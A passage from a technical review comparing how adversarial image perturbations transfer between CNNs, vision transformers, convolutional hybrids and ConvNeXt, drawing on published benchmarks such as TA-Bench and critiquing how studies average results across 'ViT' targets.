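If the deeper layers mattered more, the predictions for some of these networks would change. BoTNet, for example, has ordinary ResNet layers near the input and global attention in its last stage, so it should then share more weaknesses with a ViT.

ConViT contains no convolution as such. In most of its layers, each attention head uses the mixing matrix

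A = (1 − g) A_content + g A_position,

where A_content is ordinary attention, A_position depends only on the offset between two positions, and g is a learned gate between 0 and 1. Before training, each head looks mainly at one fixed offset, so the heads together act like a small convolution. Training can then turn the gate down. Gao and colleagues report that it stays above zero only in the early layers. ConViT also keeps the 16-pixel patches and constant grid of DeiT, on which its designers based it.

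Transfer benchmarks regularly include Visformer, LeViT and ConViT. None of the benchmarks below uses BoTNet, HaloNet or CoaT as a target, so the rows for these three networks are largely predictions, although the model clusters of Hwang's group include some networks of these kinds.

### The 2021 claim that convolution weakens transformers

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, concluded that adding convolution to a ViT improves its accuracy but makes it easier to fool. They tested ViT-B/16-Res and two sizes of T2T-ViT, which merges neighbouring tokens step by step before the main transformer blocks. They also classed Swin as a hybrid because of its shifted windows, although it has no convolution blocks.

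Their claim is based on white-box attacks with very small budgets. At a budget of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness step, AutoAttack reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 39.8% for ViT-B/16 and from 84.0% to 27.7% for the hybrid, ViT-B/16-Res. The gap is wider when counting only the images each model classified correctly before the attack. AutoAttack fooled the hybrid on about 67% of these images and the plain ViT on about 47%.

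Other results from the same study make it doubtful that convolution is responsible. DeiT-B, which is ViT-B/16 with a different training recipe, kept only 20.4% accuracy under this attack, so the ResNet hybrid's accuracy falls between those of two pure transformers with the same architecture. The four Swin models had the lowest accuracy of all the transformers, at 2.4% to 7.9%.

The comparison with T2T-ViT has a similar weakness. Shao and colleagues compare T2T-ViT-14, which scored 12.9%, with ViT-S/16, which scored 48.1% but has more than twice as many parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. DeiT-S has the same number of parameters as T2T-ViT-14 and no such pretraining. It scored 30.2%, so using it for the comparison reduces the gap from 35 points to 17.

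They also ran PGD and kept only the low or only the high frequencies of each perturbation. At a budget of 0.01, the high-frequency part reduced accuracy to 33.4% for ViT-B/16 and 7.3% for the ResNet hybrid. With the low-frequency part, accuracy was 55.8% for ViT-B/16 and 79.0% for the hybrid. Adding a ResNet front thus makes the network more sensitive to fine texture and less sensitive to broad patterns. This suggests that perturbations crafted on a CNN should transfer better to the hybrid than to the ViT.

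Shao and colleagues tested transfer with FGSM, the one-step version of I-FGSM, and presented the results as heat maps. They report that examples made on CNNs rarely fooled ViTs, that examples made on ViTs fooled other models more often, and that examples transferred well among the T2T-ViTs. They also found that the T2T modules made transformers more robust to a direct FGSM attack, but less robust to PGD and AutoAttack.

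In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) tested the same ResNet hybrid and T2T-ViTs, along with TNT, which runs a small transformer inside each patch. They used 1,000 images that every model classified correctly. The hybrids resisted FGSM and a PGD attack that limits the overall length of the perturbation better than plain ViTs did, but did worse against an attack that changes only a few pixels. Aldahdooh and colleagues concluded that convolutional modules do not necessarily improve robustness.

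Their transfer results also appear as heat maps, for FGSM and the Square attack. Transfer between families was low, and it fell as models within a family grew larger. Square examples made on plain or hybrid transformers fooled CNNs more often than examples made on CNNs fooled transformers.

In one of their defence tests, they attacked each model directly with PGD at 4/255, then compressed the images as JPEGs, which removes fine detail. ViT-B/16 still misclassified 90.2% of its images, the ResNet hybrid 57.5%, TNT 38.4%, ResNet-50 27.9% and T2T-ViT-14 25.0%. Compression therefore weakened perturbations made on the hybrids and on ResNet-50 much more than those made on the plain ViT. This fits the frequency result from Shao's group, though the ResNet hybrid takes 384-pixel images and so was not tested on equal terms.

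The two groups also disagree about how that hybrid was trained. Aldahdooh's group lists it as trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K, while Shao's group lists it as pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Its accuracy of almost 85% makes pretraining more likely.

A third study from that year, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), also compares models under white-box attacks. Under one attack, a ViT with a ResNet-50 front kept 40.8% accuracy and ViT-B/16 kept 39.5%. Under another, they kept 13.4% and 20.3%, respectively. Both fell to almost zero under the rest. Convolution did not consistently reduce robustness in these results.

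### Attacks from convolutional networks

Later benchmarks can be used to test directly whether a CNN's perturbations fool hybrids more often than pure transformers. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used ResNet-18 to perturb 1,000 ImageNet images that the models classified correctly, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps.

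Their own attack builds on the momentum method. At each step it transforms the image with a random pair of operations from a pool that includes rotation, rescaling, shuffling of blocks and mixing with other images. It averages the gradient over several transformed copies, then makes the operations that raised the loss more likely to be chosen in the next step. The table shows transfer rates for plain attacks and for this attack with one and fifteen transformed copies per step.

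| Attack on ResNet-18 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 7.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 16.8 |
| Momentum | 18.6 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 42.7 |
| Learned, one copy | 38.9 | 46.4 | 61.0 | 64.9 |
| Learned, fifteen copies | 65.4 | 73.0 | 88.1 | 86.8 |

Visformer was much easier to fool than ViT under every attack, as the frequency results would suggest, but Swin, which has no convolution blocks, was about as easy to fool as Visformer. Zhu and colleagues also used five other CNNs as sources. With all six sources, Swin was easier to fool than Visformer under both I-FGSM and the momentum attack. With ten copies per step, the learned attack fooled Visformer slightly more often than Swin for five of the six sources. Convolution in the target therefore cannot alone explain how easily a CNN's perturbations fool it.

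Visformer, Swin and the pooling-based transformer PiT all shrink their grids from stage to stage. PiT's rates lie between those of the other two and ViT's. PiT is usually classed as a pure transformer, although its patches overlap and it shrinks its grid with strided depthwise convolutions. The order in the table could therefore reflect the layout of the grid, the fineness of the stem or both.

Model size is another possible cause. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) tests the same four families and specifies ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and Swin-T. If Zhu's group used the same versions, the two harder targets were base-size models and the two easier ones were smaller.

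Results from Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that size affects how easily attacks fool Swin. Their paper, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, uses gradients from an ensemble of CNNs and transformers to create each perturbation. The targets include Swin-B, which is about three times the size of Swin-T. All seven attacks they built on I-FGSM fooled Swin-B less often than Visformer. The strongest, which combines gradients from the image regions that the source models focus on with gradients from the remaining regions, fooled Swin-B on 21.8% of images and Visformer on 38.0%. The source models also differ from Zhu's, so size is only one possible reason for the reversal.

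ViT remains the hardest of the four targets to fool in more recent attacks crafted on CNNs. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a basic ensemble attack on four CNNs fooled ViT on 32.2% of images, PiT on 52.6%, Visformer on 67.5% and Swin on 65.3%. *Latent Transfer Attack*, which searches the latent space of a generative model for adversarial images, used a ResNet-50 as its source model and fooled ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images. It averaged 86.5% over all four targets, which implies about 92% on the other three.

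### Attacks from transformers

If convolution simply made a transformer weaker, perturbations made on other transformers should also fool hybrids easily. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured this transfer in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, using 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives their results for the momentum attack.

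| Source | CaiT-S | DeiT-B | ConViT-B | PiT-B | Visformer-S | LeViT-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 33.8 |
| CaiT-S | – | 90.2 | 88.5 | 54.8 | 55.1 | 54.8 |
| PiT-B | 34.7 | 33.9 | 37.8 | – | 44.5 | 38.3 |
| Visformer-S | 41.0 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 50.4 | – | 49.4 |

Perturbations crafted on ViT or CaiT fooled Visformer and LeViT, which use convolution in their early layers, much less often than they fooled DeiT. The 2021 claim therefore holds for transfer only when the perturbation comes from a CNN.

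Differences in general robustness cannot explain this table. Perturbations from ViT fooled DeiT far more often than they fooled Visformer (64.3% against 36.5%), while perturbations from PiT fooled Visformer more often than they fooled DeiT (44.5% against 33.9%). If one target were simply more robust, perturbations from both sources would fool it less often.

CaiT, DeiT and ConViT keep a constant grid of 16-pixel patches, like ViT. PiT, Visformer and LeViT have overlapping first layers and a shrinking grid. Perturbations transfer more easily within each group than between them, though transfer from PiT to LeViT is only slightly higher than from PiT to ConViT. Benchmarks count PiT as a pure transformer, but it behaves like the convolutional hybrids Visformer and LeViT. All three have both overlapping first layers and a shrinking grid, so the table cannot separate the effects of these two features.

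ConViT fits its prediction best of all the hybrids. In all 20 comparisons (five attacks on each of the four sources), its rate is within four points of DeiT's. Initializing the attention as a convolution evidently has little effect on transfer once the network is trained. ConViT's training settings, largely adopted from DeiT, could contribute to the match.

Visformer and LeViT also resemble each other, but less closely. Attacks from ViT, CaiT and PiT fool them at rates that differ by at most 7.3 points. These results don't support the prediction that Visformer should be more like a CNN, because transformer perturbations fool it about as often as they fool LeViT, or slightly more often. A whole convolutional stage after the stem seems to make little difference to how well these attacks transfer.

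The same pairs appear in the 2025 results. Across the seven I-FGSM-based attacks of Zou and colleagues, the results for ConViT and DeiT-B never differed by more than 5.0 points, and those for Visformer and LeViT never differed by more than 4.9. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) includes, for comparison, an attack that randomly alters the image's frequencies at each step. With DeiT-B as its source, this attack fooled ConViT on 90.5% of images but Visformer on only 44.7%, slightly below the 47.9% for Inception-v3, an ordinary CNN without attention.

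### Hybrids as sources

A Visformer's gradient passes back through attention layers and then overlapping convolutions before it reaches the pixels. Its perturbations might therefore work on both CNNs and transformers. Zhu's group used each of its ten models as a source, and the averages below are calculated from the group's momentum results on individual targets.

| Source | Six CNNs | ViT | Swin |
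|---|---|---|---|
| Visformer | 54.4 | 34.5 | 64.3 |
| ViT | 47.5 | – | 60.6 |
| PiT | 47.3 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| Swin | 37.1 | 22.5 | – |

Of these four sources, Visformer transferred best to CNNs. ResNet-18 transferred even better to most other CNNs, but the two did about equally well on Inception-v4, fooling it on about 51% of images. Visformer transferred much better than ResNet-18 to transformers, fooling ViT on 34.5% of images against 18.6%, and Swin on 64.3% against 42.7%. Averaged over the nine models other than the source, Visformer had the highest fooling rate of the ten sources, 53.3%, just above DenseNet-121's 53.1%. It also had the highest average, 95.8%, when the learned attack replaced momentum.

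This hybrid is therefore a good choice for an attacker who can use only one source. It is less clear that convolution is the reason, because pure transformers can be strong sources too. In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 study, momentum perturbations from CaiT, a pure transformer, fooled four normally trained CNNs on an average of 43.7% of images, compared with 40.8% for Visformer, 32.0% for PiT and 29.0% for ViT.

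The ranking also changes with the attack. Zhang's group proposed removing the tokens with the most extreme gradients at each layer during backpropagation, on the theory that these extremes reflect quirks of the source. With this change, PiT's average on the four CNNs more than doubled to 68.0%, overtaking Visformer at 62.2% and CaiT at 54.0%. PiT had evidently been a poor source partly because of how the attack used its gradients, so a ranking from a single attack is limited evidence about the models themselves.

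Perturbations from CNNs fooled Swin about as often as they fooled Visformer, but Swin's own momentum perturbations transferred worse than those from the other three sources. Fine early features and a grid that shrinks with depth may make a model more vulnerable to perturbations from CNNs, but they do not guarantee that its own perturbations will transfer well.

*Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* reports more recent results with Visformer as the source model. A Nesterov attack that also averages over rescaled copies of the image fooled Inception-v3 on 42.3% of images, ConViT on 35.9% and ViT on 25.8%. These rates are close to those of the 2023 momentum attack from Visformer, which fooled the same three targets on 44.5%, 39.6% and 28.1% of images.

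ConViT's value as a source is harder to judge, because benchmarks tend to use it only as a target. Zhang's group did this, as did *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025), which built its perturbations on ViT, PiT, DeiT and Visformer. ConViT and DeiT are similar as targets, which suggests that they would also be similar as sources, but Demontis's analysis of gradient size is a reason not to assume this.

### Averages that hide the hybrids

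Many papers report a single average for "ViTs" that includes hybrids. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* describes Visformer as a representative ViT, and *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) lists MaxViT, LeViT and Visformer as ViTs. Zou's group has a separate set of six hybrid models but counts Visformer, LeViT and ConViT among its nine ViTs.

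The table shows how this changes the average. In each row, the first two figures exclude the source model, and the second also excludes Visformer and, where present, LeViT. *Latent Transfer Attack* and Zou's group published the averages in the first column, and the other figures are calculated from the rates on individual targets.

| Study and source | All "ViT" targets | Without Visformer and LeViT | ViT-B/16 alone |
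|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-18, momentum | 30.5 | 28.9 | 18.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, four CNNs | 54.4 | 50.0 | 32.2 |
| *Latent Transfer Attack*, ResNet-50 | 86.5 | – | 71.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ViT-B/16, momentum | 49.9 | 55.8 | Source |
| Zou and colleagues, CNNs and transformers | 46.7 | 48.5 | 43.0 |

Including the hybrids raises the average when the source is a CNN but lowers it by almost six points when the source is a ViT. A new attack's measured transfer to "transformers" can therefore depend on the number of hybrids among the targets and the choice of source.

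Removing the hybrids does not solve the problem, because it changes the average by 1.6 and 4.4 points in the first two rows, where the average differs from ViT-B/16 by 12 and 22 points. Most of that difference comes from PiT and Swin, which usually count as pure transformers. Averaging over networks with a constant grid would be more informative than averaging over networks without convolution.

The hybrids' effects on the average sometimes cancel out. In the last row, ConViT's rate of 63.6% is well above the published average of 46.7%, while Visformer's 38.0% and LeViT's 42.9% are below it. Dropping all three would barely change the average, to about 46%, even though the rates for the nine targets range from 21.8% to 63.6%.

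The averages in the ablation tests by Zhang's group have a more basic problem. The 56.2% success rate reported for the momentum attack on "ViTs" matches the average over all eight transformers, including the source model, which the attack fools every time. Leaving out the source gives the 49.9% in the table, so more than six points of the published figure come from attacking the source rather than from transfer.

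## ConvNeXt as a source and as a target

Hybrids add convolution to a transformer, whereas ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with almost everything except the convolution copied from Swin. ConvNeXt should behave like Swin if the copied parts determine how perturbations transfer, and more like a ResNet if token mixing does.

### From ResNet to ConvNeXt in twelve steps

Liu and colleagues turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-200 into ConvNeXt-B step by step, retraining the network after each change and keeping the amount of computation roughly constant. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy after each step. They did not measure transfer, so the last column lists only possible effects on it.

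| Step | From ResNet-50 | From ResNet-200 | Possible effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13 | 78.20 | – |
| New training recipe | 78.82 | 81.14 | Changes all the weights, and so every gradient |
| Blocks redistributed across stages | 79.36 | 81.33 | Probably small |
| 4 × 4 patch stem | 79.51 | 81.59 | Changes the last layer the gradient passes through |
| Depthwise convolution, more channels | 80.50 | 81.85 | Separates token mixing from channel mixing |
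| Inverted bottleneck (wide in the middle) | 80.64 | 82.64 | Probably small |
| Depthwise convolution moved to the start of the block | 79.92 | 82.04 | Probably small |
| 7 × 7 kernels instead of 3 × 3 | 80.57 | 82.30 | Mixes over a wider area |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 80.62 | 82.19 | Makes the gradient smoother |
| One activation per block | 81.27 | 82.71 | Brings the network closer to linear |
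| Fewer normalization layers | 81.41 | 83.17 | Unclear |
| Layer instead of batch normalization | 81.47 | 83.35 | Makes the scaling depend on the image |
| Separate downsampling layers | 81.97 | 83.60 | Adds non-overlapping windows deeper in the network |

The first change is the training recipe, which accounts for 2.7 of the 5.8 points gained at the smaller size and 2.9 of the 5.4 at the larger, about as much as all the architectural changes together. Every network after the first uses the same recipe.

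Accuracy is a poor guide to which steps matter for transfer. The patch stem added 0.15 points at the smaller size, within the variation between training runs, and GELU added 0.05, yet both change how the gradient reaches the pixels. ReLU blocks the gradient through any unit whose input is negative, while GELU is smooth and lets some through. ConvNeXt also has fewer activation functions, with one GELU in each of ConvNeXt-T's 18 blocks compared with three ReLUs in each of ResNet-50's 16. That might make its loss surface smoother, which Demontis's group associated with good sources.

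The last step extends the patch grid beyond the stem. ResNet-50 shrinks its feature maps with overlapping 3 × 3 windows, while ConvNeXt uses 2 × 2 windows that do not overlap. ConvNeXt therefore follows the 4-pixel grid with coarser grids of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, as Swin does. Between the downsampling layers, 7 × 7 convolutions carry information across patch borders.

Measuring transfer from a ResNet and a ViT to every network in this series would show which step changes ConvNeXt's behaviour as a target. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller networks with three random seeds each, and a transfer study could use copies like these to estimate how much results vary between training runs.

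"A ConvNet for the 2020s" also reports ConvNeXts that keep a 14 × 14 feature grid throughout, which makes them close matches for ViTs. The small version reached 79.7% accuracy, against 79.8% for a ViT of the same width and nearly the same number of parameters, and the base version reached 82.0% against 81.8%. These pairs would make a good test of how token mixing affects transfer, although the ConvNeXts have more blocks and the ViTs use DeiT's training recipe. The main transfer benchmarks use only the standard, four-stage ConvNeXt.

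### How TA-Bench compares sources

TA-Bench, the 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues, has the most detailed measurements of ConvNeXt. It uses ten models as both sources and targets: five CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B), four transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B) and Mixer-B. The budget is 8/255 unless stated otherwise. A source's score is the average accuracy of the other nine models on its adversarial examples, so a lower score means a better source.

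Li and colleagues searched for the combination of augmentations and optimizer that gave the lowest average score over all ten sources. This combination, called the stronger attack below, is the same mix of momentum, noise, resizing, shifts and dropped patches that they used on ResNet-152.

Each target also applies its usual resizing and cropping to the adversarial image, which can misalign a patch grid that two models share. If the image is 224 pixels wide, ConvNeXt's standard enlargement to 256 pixels stretches each 4-pixel cell to about 4.6 pixels, so the source's and target's grids line up only every 32 pixels. The random shifts and resizing in the stronger attack also discourage perturbations that depend on exact alignment. TA-Bench is therefore poorly suited to detecting an advantage from a shared patch size.

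### The ranking depends on the attack

The table shows each source's score under plain I-FGSM and four versions of the stronger attack. "Dimming" adds a step that randomly scales down the pixel values. The last column uses 15 other targets, the same for every source.

| Source | Plain | Stronger | Stronger, with dimming | Stronger, 16/255 | Stronger, 15 other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.79 | 35.70 | 42.92 | 15.30 | 52.38 |
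| VGG-19 | 91.21 | 48.33 | 50.12 | 25.90 | 57.09 |
| Inception-v3 | 93.71 | 58.62 | 60.55 | 34.86 | 69.70 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.46 | 52.98 | 44.00 | 34.78 | 55.51 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.32 | 33.64 | 32.47 | 18.87 | 42.48 |
| ViT-B | 90.28 | 32.74 | 36.74 | 13.16 | 42.13 |
| DeiT-B | 90.28 | 36.58 | 39.57 | 20.68 | 48.85 |
| BEiT-B | 89.56 | 33.72 | 35.94 | 14.12 | 42.27 |
| Swin-B | 94.81 | 45.24 | 46.16 | 27.66 | 48.68 |
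| Mixer-B | 94.37 | 46.60 | 44.30 | 21.99 | 67.43 |

ConvNeXt-B is one of the four best sources in every column. ResNet-50 is slightly better than ConvNeXt-B under the plain attack, slightly worse under the stronger one, and better again when the budget doubles.

Small changes to the attack can matter more than the choice between these two networks. Adding only uniform noise to I-FGSM lowered ConvNeXt-B's score by 5.5 points, to 82.78%, and ResNet-50's by 2.8 points, to 85.01%, which put ConvNeXt-B first among the ten. Adding dimming to the stronger attack raised ResNet-50's score by 7.2 points and lowered EfficientNetV2-M's by 9.0. Li and colleagues chose the attack without dimming because its average score was slightly better (42.42% against 43.28%), and that choice favoured ResNet-50 and ViT-B over ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNetV2-M.

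The gaps between sources also depend on the attack. The best and worst sources score 7.7 points apart under I-FGSM and 25.9 points apart under the stronger attack. Mixer-B and Swin-B look almost useless as sources under I-FGSM, where their examples fool the other models about 5% of the time, but under the stronger attack their examples succeed more than half the time.

Each average in the first four columns excludes the source model, so no two sources are tested on the same nine targets. ConvNeXt-B's average includes ViT-B, which is often the harder target, while ViT-B's average includes ConvNeXt-B instead. In one test with ResNet-50 examples, accuracy was 48.32% for ViT-B and 28.52% for ConvNeXt-B. With a gap that size, swapping one for the other would change a nine-target average by 2.2 points, more than the 0.9 points that separate the two sources under the stronger attack.

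The last column removes this problem. It covers seven CNNs, including ConvNeXt V2-L, and eight networks that Li and colleagues class as transformers. On these targets, ViT-B, BEiT-B and ConvNeXt-B are within 0.4 points of one another, and ResNet-50 is about ten points behind. The targets are mostly large, recent networks, so ConvNeXt-B's advantage over ResNet-50 may be greatest against modern models. Architectural similarity to the targets does not fully explain this advantage, because only one target is a ConvNeXt.

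Li and colleagues conclude that transformers are generally better sources than traditional CNNs. Under the stronger attack, their figures support this for ViT-B and BEiT-B, but DeiT-B is slightly worse than ResNet-50 and Swin-B is almost ten points worse. ConvNeXt-B, which has no attention, does better than DeiT-B and Swin-B. Since ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but still differ, some of this variation must come from training.

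Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B also differ as sources, by 6.5 points under the plain attack and 11.6 under the stronger one, although they have the same kind of stem, stages and normalization. If the gap persisted when the attacker changed how gradients flow through the source, that would suggest that token mixing contributes to it.

### Changing the gradient inside ConvNeXt

Linearized backpropagation (LinBP) runs the network normally in the forward direction but skips some of the activations on the way back. Suppose an activation turns a value a into h = σ(a). The normal gradient is

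∂L/∂a = σ′(a) · ∂L/∂h,

and LinBP replaces it with ∂L/∂h. With ReLU, σ′ is either 0 or 1, so LinBP restores the gradients that ReLU would have blocked. With GELU, σ′ varies smoothly, so there is less to restore.

On ConvNeXt-B, LinBP did not help plain I-FGSM, where the score rose from 88.32% to 89.05%. With the stronger attack, it lowered the score from 33.64% to 18.81%, close to the best result in TA-Bench, which was 18.61% for self-ensemble on DeiT-B. Li and colleagues used 500 other images to choose the LinBP layer separately for each source and attack. For ConvNeXt-B, they chose the same layer with both attacks, so the difference comes from the attack LinBP was combined with.

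The pattern was the same at 16/255, and ResNet-50 showed the opposite one:

| Source | Plain: normal → LinBP | Stronger: normal → LinBP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.99 → 51.00 | 15.30 → 15.39 |
| VGG-19 | 80.93 → 69.69 | 25.90 → 24.86 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 90.96 → 93.56 | 34.78 → 76.05 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.34 → 77.26 | 18.87 → 5.35 |
| ViT-B | 82.21 → 84.32 | 13.16 → 17.55 |
| Swin-B | 89.18 → 90.36 | 27.66 → 50.74 |
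| Mixer-B | 89.61 → 89.58 | 21.99 → 64.17 |

The ResNet-50 result has a simple explanation. Skipping ReLU derivatives smooths the gradient, and averaging over random augmentations has a similar effect, so skipping the derivatives adds little when the attack already averages. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues lists LinBP among the early changes to backpropagation that substantially improve transfer from CNNs. The TA-Bench results suggest that, at least for ResNet-50, this improvement depends on using a simple base attack.

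LinBP's large benefit to ConvNeXt-B under the stronger attack is harder to explain. GELU alone can't be the reason, because Swin-B, ViT-B and Mixer-B also use it and LinBP made them worse sources. The small number of nonlinearities can't be the reason either, since a Mixer layer contains little besides matrix multiplications, normalization and two GELUs. The benefit does hold up on the 15 targets that Li and colleagues did not use for tuning, where LinBP lowered ConvNeXt-B's score from 42.48% to 30.81%, the best result for any source using an off-the-shelf model. It also held when the limit applied to the perturbation's overall length instead of to each pixel, with the score falling from 45.74% to 30.87%.

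In a block that computes x + f(x), the gradient returns partly through the skip connection and partly through f. Another method, the skip gradient method (SGM), shrinks the part that comes through f. With plain I-FGSM at 8/255, SGM affected ConvNeXt-B much as it did the CNNs, lowering its score and those of ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2-M by 15 to 17 points. The scores of the four transformers and Mixer-B fell by only 3 to 6 points.

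That division disappears with the stronger attack, SGM. On the 15 other targets, SGM lowered Swin-B's score by 16.8 points, ConvNeXt-B's by 8.9 and ResNet-50's by 2.5. This left Swin-B at 31.88%, slightly better than ConvNeXt-B's 33.54%. Swin-B's poor results in the main ranking therefore reflect how those attacks use its gradient more than a lasting disadvantage of windowed attention.

Not every modification helps ConvNeXt. With the stronger attack, methods that target features in a middle layer scored from 27.26% to 69.01%, depending on how they measured the change in those features. The lowest score was much worse than the score with no modification.

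### ConvNeXt V2 as a source

The eight standard models in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues don't include a ConvNeXt. *RaPA* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a newer version, the 198-million-parameter ConvNeXt V2-L, as one of its source models for targeted attacks. A targeted attack has to make the target model give one particular wrong answer, which is much harder than causing just any error.

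Their attack randomly deletes a small share of the source's weights at every step, which stops the perturbation from relying on a few of them. In a preliminary test, removing the 0.5% of ResNet-50's weights that mattered most to each adversarial example cut the success rates of seven earlier attacks on ResNet-50 itself from at least 98% to between 16% and 51%.

The table shows average targeted success rates at a budget of 16/255 for this attack and for clean feature mixup (CFM), an earlier method that mixes features from other, unaltered images into the source's features. The averages for ResNet-50 and ViT leave out the source and are calculated from the rates on individual targets. The "transformers" include ConViT, the hybrid LeViT, and CLIP, a model trained on images with text.

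| Source | CFM: CNNs | CFM: transformers | RaPA: CNNs | RaPA: transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.3 | 32.2 | 88.0 | 44.9 |
| ViT | 40.1 | 82.9 | 51.1 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 20.6 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 56.7 |
| DINOv2-L | 20.0 | 27.7 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| MambaVision-T | 12.5 | 40.2 | 63.8 | 64.9 |

Although ConvNeXt V2-L is a convolutional network, its perturbations transferred somewhat better to transformers than to CNNs, while ResNet-50's transferred better to CNNs. ConvNeXt V2-L's results resemble those of DINOv2-L, a large ViT trained without labels.

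However, the comparison may separate old networks from new ones as much as convolution from attention, because all ten CNN targets are older designs, such as VGG-16 and Inception-v3. ConvNeXt V2 was also designed together with a pretraining method in which the network fills in hidden parts of images, and that training may have made it more like a transformer.

ConvNeXt V2-L was a mediocre source with CFM and a much better one with random deletion, which roughly doubled both averages. This may be partly because the attack deletes weights only from linear and normalization layers. ResNet-50 has a single linear layer, at the end. ConvNeXt's 1 × 1 convolutions are equivalent to linear layers, and if the code implements them as linear layers, the attack can delete from most of the network's weights.

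MambaVision-T, which combines state-space layers with attention, gained even more and ended up ahead of ConvNeXt V2-L on both groups. This is one measurement of a state-space source, but the networks differ too much in size and training to attribute the result to MambaVision-T's token mixing.

### ConvNeXt as a target

TA-Bench allows a direct comparison of ConvNeXt and Swin as targets. It reports each target's accuracy on adversarial examples from three source models, so a higher figure means more resistance. The ResNet-50 and ViT-B examples come from the stronger attack with SGM, and the ResNet-152 examples come from the stronger attack alone.

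| Target | ResNet-50 examples | ResNet-152 examples | ViT-B examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.72 | 7.14 | 28.32 |
| Inception-v3 | 7.92 | 10.22 | 36.40 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 29.42 | 32.38 | 37.24 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.52 | 29.20 | 33.66 |
| Mixer-B | 38.70 | 46.14 | 25.92 |
| BEiT-B | 36.82 | 35.06 | 15.60 |
| DeiT-B | 47.64 | 48.46 | 28.76 |
| Swin-B | 47.66 | 50.24 | 23.26 |

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ConvNeXt-B much more often than Swin-B, while those made on ViT-B fooled Swin-B more often than ConvNeXt-B. A difference in general robustness can't explain this reversal, because a more robust network would be fooled less often by both sets. ConvNeXt-B must share more weaknesses with ResNet-50 than Swin-B does, and fewer with ViT-B.

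In this test, ConvNeXt behaves more like a CNN than its resemblance to Swin would suggest. All four convolutional targets resisted ViT-B examples better than ResNet-50 examples, and the other four targets showed the reverse. Attention does not explain this split, since Mixer-B has none but falls on the same side as the transformers. Neither does the patch stem, which ConvNeXt-B shares with the transformers and Mixer-B, or the shrinking grid, which Swin-B shares with the CNNs.

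However, ConvNeXt-B behaves very differently as a target from a typical older CNN. VGG-19's accuracy on ResNet-50 examples was 2.72%, about 26 points below ConvNeXt-B's. The closest match to ConvNeXt-B in the table is EfficientNetV2-M, another CNN from the 2020s, whose accuracy is within four points of ConvNeXt-B's for all three sources. EfficientNetV2-M has an ordinary convolutional stem and batch normalization, so replacing these may have little effect on a CNN's behaviour as a target.

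In TA-Bench, Swin-B resisted ResNet-50 examples about as well as ViT-B did (47.66% against 48.32%). This is surprising given the hybrid results, in which Zhu's group found Swin far easier to fool than ViT with perturbations from ResNet-18. Zhu's group probably used the smaller Swin-T, and their attack and budget were different. Part of the contrast between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B may come from the particular Swin in the benchmark.

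Pretraining could also contribute. Liu and colleagues list both ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B with and without pretraining on the larger ImageNet set, and TA-Bench does not specify which versions it used. If only one had that pretraining, the two models would differ in more than token mixing. DeiT-B shows how much training can matter, because it has the same architecture as ViT-B but still resisted adversarial examples made on ViT-B better than Swin-B did.

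TA-Bench also tested seven generator attacks, all built on ResNet-152. All seven fooled ConvNeXt-B more easily than Swin-B, which fits the other results. Five of them also fooled Mixer-B more easily than ConvNeXt-B, whereas the stronger iterative attack on the same ResNet-152 left Mixer-B with 17 points more accuracy than ConvNeXt-B. ConvNeXt's ranking against Swin is therefore more consistent in these tests than its ranking against Mixer.

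The 2025 generator tests by Nakka and Alahi, with VGG-16 as the source, also included ConvNeXt. The four earlier generators in their comparison had these success rates:

| Target | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 44.3 | 51.3 |
| ConvMixer | 35.8 | 48.6 |
| Visformer | 28.7 | 44.6 |
| LeViT | 29.0 | 39.5 |
| MLP-Mixer | 24.6 | 31.7 |
| MaxViT | 12.7 | 18.4 |

ConvNeXt was harder to fool than the average CNN in the same tests, but easier to fool than these hybrids and the Mixer. ConvMixer, the other network here that combines patches with depthwise convolution, had the closest result to ConvNeXt's. MaxViT has a convolution in every block, yet its rates were low, so convolution alone does not make a network an easy target for a CNN's perturbations.

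Nakka and Alahi's generator, which disrupts a single neuron in the source model, raised the rate on ConvNeXt to 70.9%, compared with 71.1% on Visformer and 32.4% on the Mixer. This stronger attack nearly closed the gap between ConvNeXt and Visformer but widened the one between ConvNeXt and the Mixer.

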